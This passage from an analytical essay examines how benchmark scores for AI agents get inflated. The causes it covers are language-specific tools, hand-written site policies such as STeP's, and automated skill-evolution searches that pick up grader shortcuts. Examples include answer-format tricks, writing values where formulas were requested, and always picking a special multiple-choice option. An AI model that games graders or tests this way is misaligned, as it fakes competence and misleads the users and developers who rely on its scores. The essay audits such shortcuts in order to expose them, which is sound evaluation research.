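Opus does much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Clojure and clearly worse in F#. All the models had the same kind of scaffold, so a missing tool for one language can't by itself explain why their ranking changes between languages. Each language has few tasks, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

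SWE-agent's relatively high Rust score on SWE-bench Multilingual also supports this. A Python checker can't have helped it there, but Rust's compiler gives detailed error messages, which perhaps provide much of the same help.

None of these figures shows how many more points a Python-only tool adds in Python than in other languages. Measuring that would require running an agent with and without the tool on matched tasks in at least two languages. Yang and colleagues ran this comparison in Python for SWE-agent's syntax check, but no published study appears to have run it on matched tasks in another language. It is therefore plausible, but not measured, that such tools inflate SWE-bench scores relative to general programming skill. For SWE-agent's syntax check, the inflation is at most a few points.

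### Website addresses in STeP

The clearest case of an agent fitted to its benchmark comes from WebArena, which tests agents on 812 web tasks, such as posting a question in a suitable forum. The tasks run on copies of six websites, including Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. The leading agent in 2024, STeP, solved 35.8% of the tasks. This was more than twice the result of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over 10 percentage points ahead of the next-best agent.

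*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) examined STeP, whose developers had written fixed procedures, or policies, for the kinds of task in WebArena. Several tasks on WebArena's copy of Reddit require the agent to visit a user's profile. STeP's policy for this adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address, so the agent doesn't have to find the profile by looking at the page and clicking on links, which is a large part of what a web agent is supposed to be good at.

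The policy works only as long as Reddit keeps this URL format. Real websites change, but WebArena's copies do not, so an agent loses no points for relying on such details. Kapoor and colleagues add that a task may call policies dozens of times, so small risks build up. For instance, if each call had a 1% chance of failing after a redesign, a task with 30 calls would fail about 26% of the time.

They expect STeP's accuracy to be drastically lower on unseen websites, because none of its policies would apply. The argument is convincing, but they did not test it. They also found errors in STeP's evaluation, which counted some failed tasks as successes and left out eight tasks. It is therefore unknown how many of the 35.8 points come from the policies.

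### A reset rule on ARC-AGI-3

Rodionov (2026) measured this in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, though again outside programming languages. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive visual puzzles whose rules the agent has to discover. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs. Rodionov compared a general agent, which runs unchanged on several benchmarks, with one he built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent scored higher with every model he tried, although he had given it no extra rules or solutions. It mainly sorts its observations by level and attempt, has to keep a written account of how the game works, and leaves restarts to a script.

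He then gave the general agent only the last of these. Both agents already had a description of the game that told them to reset after a "game over" and to avoid resetting otherwise. In the modified version, the prompt forbade the model to reset. When the model reported a "game over", a small script reset the game and let the model continue.

| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With reset rule | Specialised agent | Share of gap closed | Extra cost of the rule |
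|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% | 60% | 197% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% | 48% | 126% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 49% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 34% | 5% |

So one scripted rule closed between a third and three fifths of the gap. It may have done so partly by making the agent work longer. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, a weighted count of the text the model reads and writes roughly tripled, and Rodionov points out that his experiments can't separate the effect of better control from that of additional computation. But with GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, the score rose by 7.3 points while that count rose by only 11%, which makes extra computation a less likely explanation there. The gap was also smaller with the stronger model, about 7 points instead of 18. Most of these averages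 come from three rounds of 25 games, so the gain of 2.4 points in the last row may be due to chance.

This is a milder case than STeP because the rule encodes nothing about particular puzzles and helps with any ARC-AGI-3 game, including new ones. It is still useless elsewhere, since a task without a "game over" never triggers it. Rodionov also used ARC-AGI-3 to develop a more general change that could help on other tasks, an instruction to stop and report when in difficulty. The instruction raised the ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, then raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons on a set of maze puzzles. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, its effects ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points.

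### Is specialisation just good engineering?

A developer might well object that there is nothing wrong with this. Programmers often use language-specific tools, and a firm that works only in Python, like the one in the previous section, benefits from them.

Kapoor and colleagues partly agree. They say that an agent that does very well on a Python benchmark but can't program in any other language may or may not be a problem, depending on what the agent is for. They say the same of STeP. Its developers wanted to build reusable policies for a fixed set of tasks known in advance, and their choices make sense for that purpose. The score misleads only someone who uses it to predict how the agent will perform on other websites, as a company might when choosing a web agent from the leaderboard.

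The defence works as long as the claim made for an agent is no broader than what the agent was built to do. Rodionov easily meets this condition, since he labels his specialised agent as specific to ARC-AGI-3 and uses its score only to study what specialisation adds. Agentless is harder to defend, because Xia and colleagues present it as a way of solving software development problems in general, although they state that their tasks are in Python. They also report that OpenAI adopted it to showcase the "real-world coding performance" of GPT-4o and o1. That is a claim about coding as a whole, but the workflow has Python-only parts and was tested on Python tasks.

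Leaderboards make this problem worse by ranking specialised and general agents together. Even if STeP's developers claim nothing beyond WebArena, their agent moves every general web agent down a place, so a team that wants to be first has a reason to write its own policies for the benchmark.

It also matters how much of a specialised part someone could reuse. SWE-agent's idea of checking an edit's syntax before keeping it applies to any language, and a developer can replace flake8 with a checker for Go or Rust. STeP's policy for user profiles needs rewriting for each website that structures its URLs differently. Suppose the syntax check is worth 3 points on Python tasks and nothing on tasks in other languages. By the weighted average from the previous section, it is worth 1.2 points to a team that does 40% of its work in Python. If the developer adds equally good checkers for the team's other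 languages, it may be worth the full 3 points, and SWE-bench would no longer overstate its value to that team.

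## How does an automated search find shortcuts that nobody intended?

The developers of SWE-agent and STeP chose their special tools and policies deliberately. In agent evolution, an automated search makes these choices, so the scaffold can end up with a trick that no developer thought of. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that improve themselves. Some retrain the model, while others change only the scaffold, which is usually faster and easier to undo. Agent evolution does the latter, repeatedly trying changes and keeping those that score higher.

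### One round of the search

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLOPT*, describe a fairly careful version of this loop. Their method, SkillOpt, improves a "skill", which is a text of about 300 to 2,000 tokens that the scaffold gives the model before each task. They divide a benchmark into training, selection and test tasks, and then:

1. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current skill.
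2. A second model reads the records of the successes and failures and proposes lines to add, delete or replace.
3. The second model ranks these edits, and SkillOpt applies only the top few, so the skill never changes much in one round.
4. The agent attempts the selection tasks with the edited skill. If the score beats the current one, SkillOpt keeps the edits.
5. Otherwise SkillOpt discards them, but shows them to the second model in later rounds as examples of what didn't work.

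At the end, the best skill gets a score on the test tasks, which played no part in the search.

The second model can find a benchmark's weak points on its own by comparing the attempts that passed with those that failed. If the failures share an answer format, an obvious edit to propose is a line about that format.

With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised the score on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks, from 41.8% to 80.7%. On LiveMathematicianBench, which has multiple-choice questions about recent theorems, the score rose from 37.6% to 66.9%. These gains came from skills with only one to four accepted edits. Yang and colleagues also moved a spreadsheet skill from one scaffold, Codex, to another, Claude Code, where it added 59.7 points. The skill therefore doesn't depend on one scaffold, but it could still be a shortcut, because a trick that suits the grader would carry over too.

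Other methods evolve prompts, memories or code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, has a coding agent rewrite its own program. Zeng and colleagues compared seven methods, including one from *SkillOpt-Lite*. In that paper, Shen, Li and Zhang (2026) presented a simplified relative of SkillOpt because they wanted to know how little machinery such a search needs.

| Method | What it changes | How it decides what to keep |
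|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt-Lite | skill document | validation score, with a threshold of 2 points |
| GEPA | prompt | must beat its parent on 3 training tasks, then validation score |
| Trace2Skill | skill document | keeps every proposal |
| ReasoningBank | memory | keeps every proposal |
| HarnessLens | instructions, skills, tool descriptions | comparison on 5 or 6 training tasks, then validation score |
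| Meta-Harness | scaffold code | best training score of 5 candidates |
| AHE | the agent's whole workspace | best validation score of 5 versions |

All the validation scores in these searches came from a single attempt per task, and this turns out to matter a great deal.

### Noise in the scores

Zeng and colleagues wanted to explain why the rankings of evolution methods change from one paper to the next, and why these methods often make no progress on some benchmarks. Their Resolution Hypothesis is that the methods do propose better agents but can't reliably identify them. Resolution here means the smallest true improvement that an evaluation can distinguish from noise.

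To measure the noise, they ran each method at least 8 times for every model and benchmark they tried it on, and scored each resulting agent 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks. With six models and four benchmarks, this came to 1,030 evolution runs. (The more expensive combinations used only some of the models.)

Two things make a reported score vary. A language model doesn't do the same thing every time, so the same finished agent gets a different score when it repeats the tasks. This is evaluation noise, with standard deviation σ. A second run of the whole search also produces a different agent, which may be truly better or worse than the first. This is run-to-run variance, with standard deviation τ. For a method that someone runs once and scores once, the two add up:

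variance of the reported score = σ² + τ²

σ was between 1.0 and 3.7 points on SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA (questions about old US Treasury documents) and ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), and reached 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench. τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. The total standard deviation of a typical single-run score was 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

From these values, one can calculate how many runs per method it takes to detect a true difference of Δ points between two methods:

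N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Terminal-Bench has a standard deviation of about 4.1, and the median lead in the survey of nine papers is 3.4 points. With these values, the right-hand side is about 22.8, so each method needs 23 complete runs. The table also gives the lower and upper quartiles of the leads.

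| Benchmark | Runs to detect 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 |

Hardly anyone does this many runs. Of the 171 results in the survey, only 6 averaged more than one evolution run, and none came with an estimate of variance. Zeng and colleagues calculated how often comparing one run per method would correctly identify the best of the four methods that evolve text. The rate was 33% on Terminal-Bench and between 51% and 73% on the other three benchmarks, compared with 25% for a random guess.

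Most of the noise on Terminal-Bench comes from scoring rather than from the search, so evaluating each finished agent many times would reduce the number of runs needed from 23 to about 3.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar instability on web tasks in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They tested two methods that build up a memory as the agent works, and ran each setting three times. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs with the memory than without it. On 180 GitLab tasks, for example, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variance, so each comparison is weak evidence by itself, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. Task order also mattered. One of the methods raised the average score by 1.5 points in the benchmark's usual order, which happens to go from easy to hard, but lowered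 it by 4.5 points in a shuffled order.

A shortcut that changes the score by a large amount stands out because, in the sample-size formula, the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of Δ. With the Terminal-Bench noise, detecting a true difference of 0.8 points would take more than 400 runs, while detecting a difference of 17.6 points would take one.

### Choosing between two candidates

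A search has to make the same kind of comparison in every round, and with less data. On Terminal-Bench, the noise in a score over the 53 test tasks is about 4 points. The searches chose between candidates on 18 validation tasks, where one would expect noise of about 6.9 points, and the difference between two such scores then has a standard deviation of about 9.7 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the better of two candidates gets the higher score this often:

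| True advantage of the better candidate | Chance that it scores higher |
|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 53% |
| 3.4 points | 64% |
| 8 points | 80% |
| 17.6 points | 96% |
| 30 points | 99.9% |

This rough calculation assumes that all tasks are about equally noisy, but it shows how a search that can barely detect ordinary improvements can still find a large shortcut nearly every time.

Zeng and colleagues tested the two halves of the loop separately. To see whether a model proposes any skills worth keeping, they had one write 100 skills from records of 10 Terminal-Bench tasks, then tried each skill 16 times on each of 10 other tasks. Choosing a skill at random gave a pass rate of 49.2%, while choosing the best skill for each task gave an estimated 61.8%. Much of this rise is luck, because the highest of 100 noisy results is inflated by chance. If all 100 skills had been equally good, the same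 method would have given an estimate of 58.4%, which leaves a real advantage of about 3.4 points. The best single skill was 8.3 points above the average over all 10 tasks, but luck could account for much of that too, because each skill had only 160 attempts.

So there was something to find, though not much. The second test measured how well various selection rules identified the better skills in another pool of 100, using one attempt per skill and task. Picking the skill that had done better in that attempt was right 49.7% of the time. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better, at 45.4% to 49.0%. This test was harder than most real searches because it compared skills within a single task, where one attempt gives only a pass or a fail.

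The evidence from actual searches is more convincing. Zeng and colleagues took eight runs each of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, with two models, and rescored every version of the agent on the same 18 validation tasks, with eight attempts per task instead of one. Scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the searches, but on re-evaluation the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The agents had not improved, and some had probably got worse.

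The searches recorded a gain because they kept whichever candidate scored highest, and the top scorer has usually been lucky. Suppose an ordinary candidate happens to score 80% in one round. The search keeps it, and a better candidate tested later will probably score below 80% and be rejected. When Zeng and colleagues had SkillOpt-Lite average 16 attempts per task before each decision, the mean test score of the final agents rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the score of the best one rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. The search did better once its scores were more accurate, which supports their hypothesis, but validation required 16 times as many attempts.

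*DarwinX*, which evolves a population of scaffolds, reports a larger gap. The score that guided its search rose from 0.505 to a perfect 1.000, while the pass rate on held-out tasks was 68.3%. A gap like this can come from lucky scores or from changes that help only on the tasks used in the search. Testing on held-out tasks from the same benchmark reveals both problems, but it doesn't reveal a shortcut.

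### What the large gains consisted of

Searches have trouble with small improvements, so the gains of 10 to 40 points that some papers report need an explanation. Zeng and colleagues suspected shortcuts and audited the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They examined skills and prompts they had evolved themselves, as well as ones that other developers had released.

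As the first section reported, adding one sentence typically recovered 90% of the gain, and repairing the evaluations removed nearly all of the gain. To find the sentence for each benchmark, a language model went through the evolved text and flagged instructions that might explain the gain. The researchers checked these by hand and wrote the most likely one as a single rule. They didn't revise this rule after seeing its result. Although one sentence is enough to produce most of the gain, the rest of the evolved text may still contain something useful.

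For most of the question-answering benchmarks, the repaired grader counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference exactly or if two language models both accepted it.

The results for GPT-5.6 Luna show how much the benchmarks differ:

| Benchmark | What the shortcut relied on | Gain from evolution | Gain from one sentence | Gain from evolution after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | the grader accepts only a bare integer | +39.5 | +57.8 | +2.5 |
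| SpreadsheetBench | the grader reads formulas as empty | +38.4 | +39.9 | +5.9 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | one option is right whenever it appears | +36.8 | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA | the released version leaves out an instruction about the answer format | +21.1 | +21.4 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA | the grader requires an almost exact match | +14.1 | +15.5 | −0.7 |
| SearchQA | the grader requires an exact match | +9.1 | +6.4 | −0.1 |
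| HotpotQA | the grader requires an exact match | +6.7 | +12.6 | +5.5 |
| LiveBench-Math | the grader expects particular formats | +3.9 | not tested | +0.2 |

AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems, is the most extreme case. The unevolved GPT-5.6 Luna agent scored 11.5% under the released grader and 80.3% under the repaired one, because the released grader couldn't parse many of its correct answers. Under the released grader, evolving the prompt raised the score to 51.0%, while adding one sentence about the answer format instead raised it to 69.3%. The sentence did better because it prevented more of the answers that the grader couldn't parse.

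In this case, the unevolved agent scored about 20 points below a perfect score under the repaired grader, so evolution could have produced a real gain of at most about 20 points. Under the released grader, it appeared to add nearly 40.

### SpreadsheetBench and the empty formulas

On SpreadsheetBench, the agent writes code that edits a spreadsheet file, and the grader compares certain cells with a reference. A formula written by a script has no result until a spreadsheet program calculates it. The official evaluation calculates formulas before comparing cells. The version that Zeng and colleagues audited skipped this step, so the grader read the cell as empty and marked even a correct formula as wrong.

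Their rule for this benchmark tells the agent to calculate the answer in Python and write it as a number or text, never as a formula. With GPT-5.4 nano, the original agent scored 33.5%, the evolved agents scored 64.6%, and the original agent with this rule scored 62.5%. Recalculating the files in LibreOffice before grading raised the original agent's score to 58.0%, so most of the evolved agents' 31-point gain came from avoiding a fault in the grader.

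SkillOpt reports a score of 41.8% for GPT-5.5 without a skill, which suggests that its evaluation may have had the same fault. A skill written by people reached 72.9% in the same evaluation, so at least most of that gain didn't require an automated search.

Because of its limited resolution, the search reliably kept this shortcut only when the reward was large. Before the repair, the rule to write plain values was worth around 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano discovered it. Under the repaired grader it was still worth about 6 points, because LibreOffice can't evaluate some spreadsheet functions. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the evolution with that grader, about half of the 12 evolved agents had the rule somewhere in their text, but only 2 kept the behaviour. The validation set had 39 tasks, so 6 points meant two or three tasks, which is about the size of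 the noise.

The repaired grader still allowed a different shortcut, because it compares values and doesn't check whether a cell contains a formula. In 151 of the 281 test tasks, the instructions ask for a formula. AHE, one of the methods that rewrite the scaffold's code, gained 11 to 13 points on these tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, but only 3 to 4 points on the others. Its agents passed by writing the calculated value instead of a formula. A user who asks for a formula probably wants a cell that updates when other cells change, which a fixed number doesn't do, so this shortcut can raise the score while making the work worse.

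### LiveMathematicianBench and the option that was always right

The answer key in *LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is correct, so the regularity is in the questions. The benchmark turns theorems from new mathematics papers into five-option questions with one right answer. The agent typically has to identify the strongest statement that holds under the given assumptions. The wrong options may be too weak, too strong or slightly altered. Because the theorems are recent, a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

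He and his colleagues worried that a model might take shortcuts, such as testing each option against the question or eliminating the implausible ones, without working out the mathematics. So in some questions they replaced the correct option with "One of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven." This was meant to make a model find the true statement among the others and then realise that it could be improved. In their tests, the change made the questions much harder. Gemini-3.1-pro-preview's score fell from 43.5% to 17.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 30.6%.

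However, they added the new option only where it was the right answer, which created a simpler shortcut than the one the option was meant to prevent. Zeng and colleagues found it in 85 of the 177 questions in the splits used for evolution, and it was correct in all 85. It also appeared in 46 of the 106 test questions, so an agent that chose it whenever it appeared would get 43% of the test right without reading any mathematics.

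The search found this shortcut. Without a skill, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 37.0% overall and 60.8% on the 60 test questions that don't contain the option, so it must have answered only about 6% of the other 46 correctly. With the skill released alongside SkillOpt-Lite, it chose the option on 92% of those 46 questions, and its overall score rose to 73.8%. Its score on the 60 questions without the option went from 60.8% to 59.6%, so it had become no better at mathematics. The other two models didn't improve on those 60 questions either.

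Here a single-sentence rule worked less well than usual, recovering between 0% and 51% of the gain. The rule was to choose the option whenever it appeared, but the models often didn't follow it. GPT-5.4 nano chose the option in only 4% of the relevant questions, compared with 67% when it had the evolved skill. The skill includes a justification, the claim that the concrete options are "almost always deliberately understated". It also includes an instruction to choose the special option unless the model can argue that a concrete one is the best possible, a list of wordings to watch for, and a reminder just before the final answer. The search had therefore found both the trick and a wording that got the models to use it.

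Zeng and colleagues tried to balance the option by adding it to other questions as a wrong answer, so that an agent that always chose it would be correct on half of the questions that contained it. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers only about 34% of these questions correctly on its own, so always choosing the option would still raise its score. After evolution on the balanced questions, its score rose by 5.2 points with GEPA and 3.8 with SkillOpt-Lite, and all of the gain came from questions that contained the option.

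An ordinary check with held-out tasks would miss the shortcuts in both this case and SpreadsheetBench. The 106 test questions were new to the search but contained the same option, and the same faulty grader scored the 281 test spreadsheets.

### Gains that survived the repair

Some gains were real. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and GEPA's released prompt still improved the score by 5.5 to 7.6 points after the repair. Evolution under the repaired grader gave gains of 3.5 to 8.9 points with GEPA, and the agents found about 10 points more of the articles that they needed. SkillOpt-Lite had little or no effect on the same benchmark. (SearchQA also supplies search results, but the models answered about as well without them, so better retrieval could hardly have helped there.)

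The audit found no shortcut in four of the twelve benchmarks. On HoVer, where an agent collects articles to check a claim, gains of roughly 8 to 13 points came from better search strategies. One sentence recovered 91% of the gain for one model but only 41% to 43% for the other two, presumably because several strategies contributed to their gains. The gains on IFBench, a test of following instructions, appeared real but were only 2.7 to 3.8 points.

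PUPA shows why the one-sentence test can't identify a shortcut by itself. The benchmark tests whether an agent keeps a user's private details out of its requests to an outside model. A single sentence telling the agent to replace such details with general descriptions produced about as large a gain as the whole evolved prompt. That gain is legitimate because the benchmark is supposed to measure this behaviour. A gain from a shortcut, by contrast, disappears when someone repairs the evaluation.

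ALFWorld has a similar case in code. Meta-Harness and AHE improved two of the models by 16 to 32 points because the original agent kept only the last two steps of its work in memory. In one run, changing this setting alone added 29 points. An agent with no record of which cupboards it has searched is worse at finding things, so this was a real repair to a bad scaffold. The searches found both this repair and the shortcuts because, in each case, one change helped with most tasks at once. They keep changes that raise the score a lot, and on a badly designed benchmark the largest gains tend to come from tricks.

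A small gain after repair also doesn't always mean that the search failed. On DocVQA, which has questions about scanned documents, the unevolved agents already scored 88% to 94% under the repaired grader, so they had little room to improve. Terminal-Bench is a fairer test because DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna started 28 and 46 points below a perfect score. The best evolution method added 1.0 and 3.6 points respectively, which is within the noise of a single run.

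### Would a search find a Python trick?

Zeng and colleagues did not audit any Python-heavy coding benchmark. Agents write code in SpreadsheetBench, but the shortcut found there involved the contents of cells. Terminal-Bench was used in the noise experiments but not in the audit. So there is direct evidence that automated searches find shortcuts that exploit answer formats, grading faults and multiple-choice options, but it is an inference that they also find language-specific heuristics.

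The inference is reasonable because the mechanism works the same way wherever the extra points come from. The fictional trick from the first section, which helps with Python at the expense of other languages, adds 6.8 points on a benchmark that is 90% Python. With the noise of the 18-task validation set above, an agent with the trick would outscore the same agent without it about 76% of the time, and with 100 validation tasks, about 95% of the time. On Aider Polyglot, the trick would lower the score by 2.2 points, but because of noise, the agent with the trick would still score higher in about 41% of comparisons on 18 tasks and 30% on 100. A search on a more varied benchmark would therefore reject the trick more often than not, but it would need many tasks to do so reliably.

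The effects of real heuristics may well be too small to find in this way. SWE-agent's syntax check raised its score on SWE-bench Lite by about 3 points. At the same noise levels, a search would select the agent with the check only 62% of the time with 18 tasks and 77% of the time with 100 tasks. By this reasoning, a search is more likely to find a crude language-specific change, such as repairing a tool that breaks on most Python files, than a subtle one.

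One evolved skill from the Terminal-Bench experiments illustrates how a search can fit an agent to its coding tasks. It tied for the best average result of the 100 skills in its pool, 11.4 points above the unevolved agent on 11 tasks, though some of that lead is probably luck. Part of the skill is an instruction to use exactly the names and error messages that the task specifies, which is good advice in any programming language. Another part covers how to feed text to tokenizers and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for a language model or a search engine. Two of the 11 tasks, count-dataset-tokens and mteb-retrieve, require this, and records of both went into writing the skills. Few programmers spend close to two-elevenths of their time on such work, so the benchmark probably overstates how useful this advice is to them.

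*Beneath the Surface* (2026) observes that a change to a scaffold can improve an agent's performance on the tasks that provide feedback but disrupt its behaviour on others. A search on an all-Python benchmark could therefore keep an edit that breaks the agent's handling of Go.

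## Do gains made on Python tasks carry over to other languages and other work?

A change that helps with Python doesn't have to hurt everything else, as the fictional trick did. Most real changes to a scaffold probably do some good in other languages too, and a Python benchmark misleads less the more they do. Suppose a change adds g points on Python tasks and s × g points on tasks in other languages, with s between 0 and 1. Someone who does a fraction p of their work in Python then gains g × (p + (1 − p)s) points. An all-Python benchmark shows the full g, so

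inflation = (1 − p)(1 − s)g

For a user who works in Python 40% of the time, a 30-point gain on a Python benchmark overstates the benefit by 18 points if none of the gain carries over to their other work, by 9 points if half does, and not at all if all of it does.

Researchers can estimate s by running a finished agent, unchanged, on tasks that played no part in its development. Few groups seem to have done this with coding agents, and most of their tests change both the language and the kind of task.

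### How the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves an agent

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran several tests of this kind on agents that had rewritten their own scaffolds. Their starting agent was deliberately crude. It had a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. The system then repeats the following steps 80 times:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
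2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task on which this agent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The agent makes the change in its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is poor.

Zhang and colleagues ran one search on SWE-bench Verified and another on Aider Polyglot. I will call the best agent from each the SWE-bench agent and the Polyglot agent. During the searches, the SWE-bench agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Polyglot agent used o3-mini, which was much cheaper. A single search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, which helps explain why researchers in this field so rarely repeat experiments.

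The search on SWE-bench used at most 200 of the 500 tasks. By my count of the published list, 153 of these come from Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. Django makes up about 77% of the list, compared with 46% of the full benchmark. A search on these tasks could easily have fitted the agent to Python, and to Django in particular.

### From SWE-bench to Polyglot and back

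Zhang and colleagues tested each agent on the other agent's benchmark and with other models. The starting scores in the two cross-benchmark tests match those of o3-mini on Polyglot and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench, so the tests presumably used those models.

| Agent | Tested on | Model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | +30.0 |
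| SWE-bench agent | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | +40.5 |
| SWE-bench agent | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | +10.0 |
| SWE-bench agent | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | +14.7 |
| Polyglot agent | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | +16.5 |
| Polyglot agent | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | +1.3 |
| Polyglot agent | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | +1.2 |
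| Polyglot agent | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% | +4.5 |

On Polyglot, the SWE-bench agent gained 14.7 points, 89% of the 16.5 points gained by the agent from a search on Polyglot itself. It solved 65 of the 225 exercises, four fewer than the Polyglot agent, although 85% of the 225 are in languages that its search never used. On SWE-bench, the Polyglot agent gained 4.5 points, 15% of the SWE-bench agent's 30.0-point gain.

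The agent from the all-Python benchmark did well in six languages, while the agent from the six-language benchmark did badly in Python. Taken at face value, these results are the opposite of what one would expect if Python benchmarks produced agents that were good only at Python.

The two percentages depend on comparing each agent with one that evolved on the benchmark being tested, though. A measure closer to s in the formula divides each agent's gain on the other benchmark by its gain on the benchmark it evolved on. By this measure, the SWE-bench agent carried over 49% of its gain (14.7 of 30.0 points) and the Polyglot agent 27% (4.5 of 16.5), so the two directions look much less different. Neither ratio is a clean estimate of s, because a point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on the other and the benchmarks differ in much more than language.

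If we treat the runs as independent samples, the 4.5-point gain on SWE-bench has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. The 14.7-point gain on Polyglot has a standard error of about 3.8 points and is almost certainly real.

The 30.0-point gain used for comparison on SWE-bench is probably an overestimate. It was measured on tasks that also guided the search, and the agent that scores best in a search usually owes part of its score to luck. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best Polyglot agent on the whole benchmark, its gain fell to 16.5 points, from 24.0 on the 50 tasks used in the search. If the SWE-bench gain shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 20.6 points, and the Polyglot agent's share of that gain would rise from 15% to 22%.

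A more serious problem is that the Polyglot agent evolved with o3-mini but was tested on SWE-bench with Claude. With Claude, it hardly improved even on Polyglot, where its gains were 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models. I find that hard to accept, since 1.3 points is three exercises out of 225. It seems more likely that much of what the search found on Polyglot compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude didn't have. An agent that gains almost nothing with Claude on Polyglot can't be expected to gain much with Claude on SWE-bench, whatever the languages are.

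Transfer looks stronger when the model is held fixed. With o3-mini, the SWE-bench agent gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench and 14.7 on Polyglot. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Polyglot agent gained 1.3 points on Polyglot and 4.5 on SWE-bench. Both agents gained more on the other benchmark than on their own. The Polyglot agent has not been run on SWE-bench with o3-mini. A large gain there would mean that the weak transfer came from the change of model, while a small one would point to the benchmarks.

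### A Python rule in the evolved code

The SWE-bench agent transferred so well because the repairs made to its crude starting version help in any language. Its editor can now show a range of lines and replace a particular piece of text. The agent also makes several attempts at a task and has another model choose the best one. The repaired memory setting helped on ALFWorld in the same way.

But the search also produced a language-specific heuristic. One of the changes that led to the SWE-bench agent added a check on the finished patch. If the patch is empty or changes only test files, the agent starts again, with up to three attempts in total. The idea works in any language, but the code treats a file as a test only if its path starts with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py".

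Go projects usually keep tests beside the source in files that end with "_test.go", and Java projects usually keep them under "src/test". The check would treat these tests as source code and accept a patch that contained only tests. Even among Python projects, it recognises the top-level "tests" folder in Django and Sphinx but misses Astropy's tests, which are spread over folders inside the package. All 60 tasks in the first two stages of evaluation came from Django and Sphinx.

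Zeng and colleagues audited no Python-heavy coding benchmark, so this is rare direct evidence that an automated search can put a Python-specific rule into a coding agent. The search added the rule even though o1's instructions asked for tools that work in any repository and warned against repository-specific details. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many points the rule adds, so its effect on the score is unknown. It probably does no harm in other languages. A Go user doesn't get the retry that a Django user would, which is roughly what happens with SWE-agent's syntax check.

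### A search on Python exercises alone

The move from SWE-bench to Polyglot changes the language, the size of the tasks and the amount of existing code at once. To test the effect of language alone, Zhang and colleagues ran another search using only the Python exercises in Polyglot, then tested the resulting agent on the other five languages. The exercises come from the same platform and have the same form, so this test isolates language better than their others.

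The Python-only agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the search on all six languages, but worse on the other languages. It still did far better in those languages than the starting agent, and also beat Aider, the hand-built tool the benchmark was made for. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements "do not overfit to a specific programming language".

I think the results support the weaker conclusion that most of the improvement was general. An agent with a modest Python-specific component would also produce this pattern, doing slightly better on Python and slightly worse elsewhere than an agent that evolved on everything. Chance could produce it too, because the samples are small. Polyglot has only 34 Python exercises, so each is worth 2.9 points. At pass rates of around 30%, the difference between two agents on these exercises has a standard error of about 11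 points. For the 191 exercises in other languages, it is still almost 5 points. The fictional trick, which adds 8 points in Python and subtracts 4 elsewhere, could easily go undetected in this experiment.

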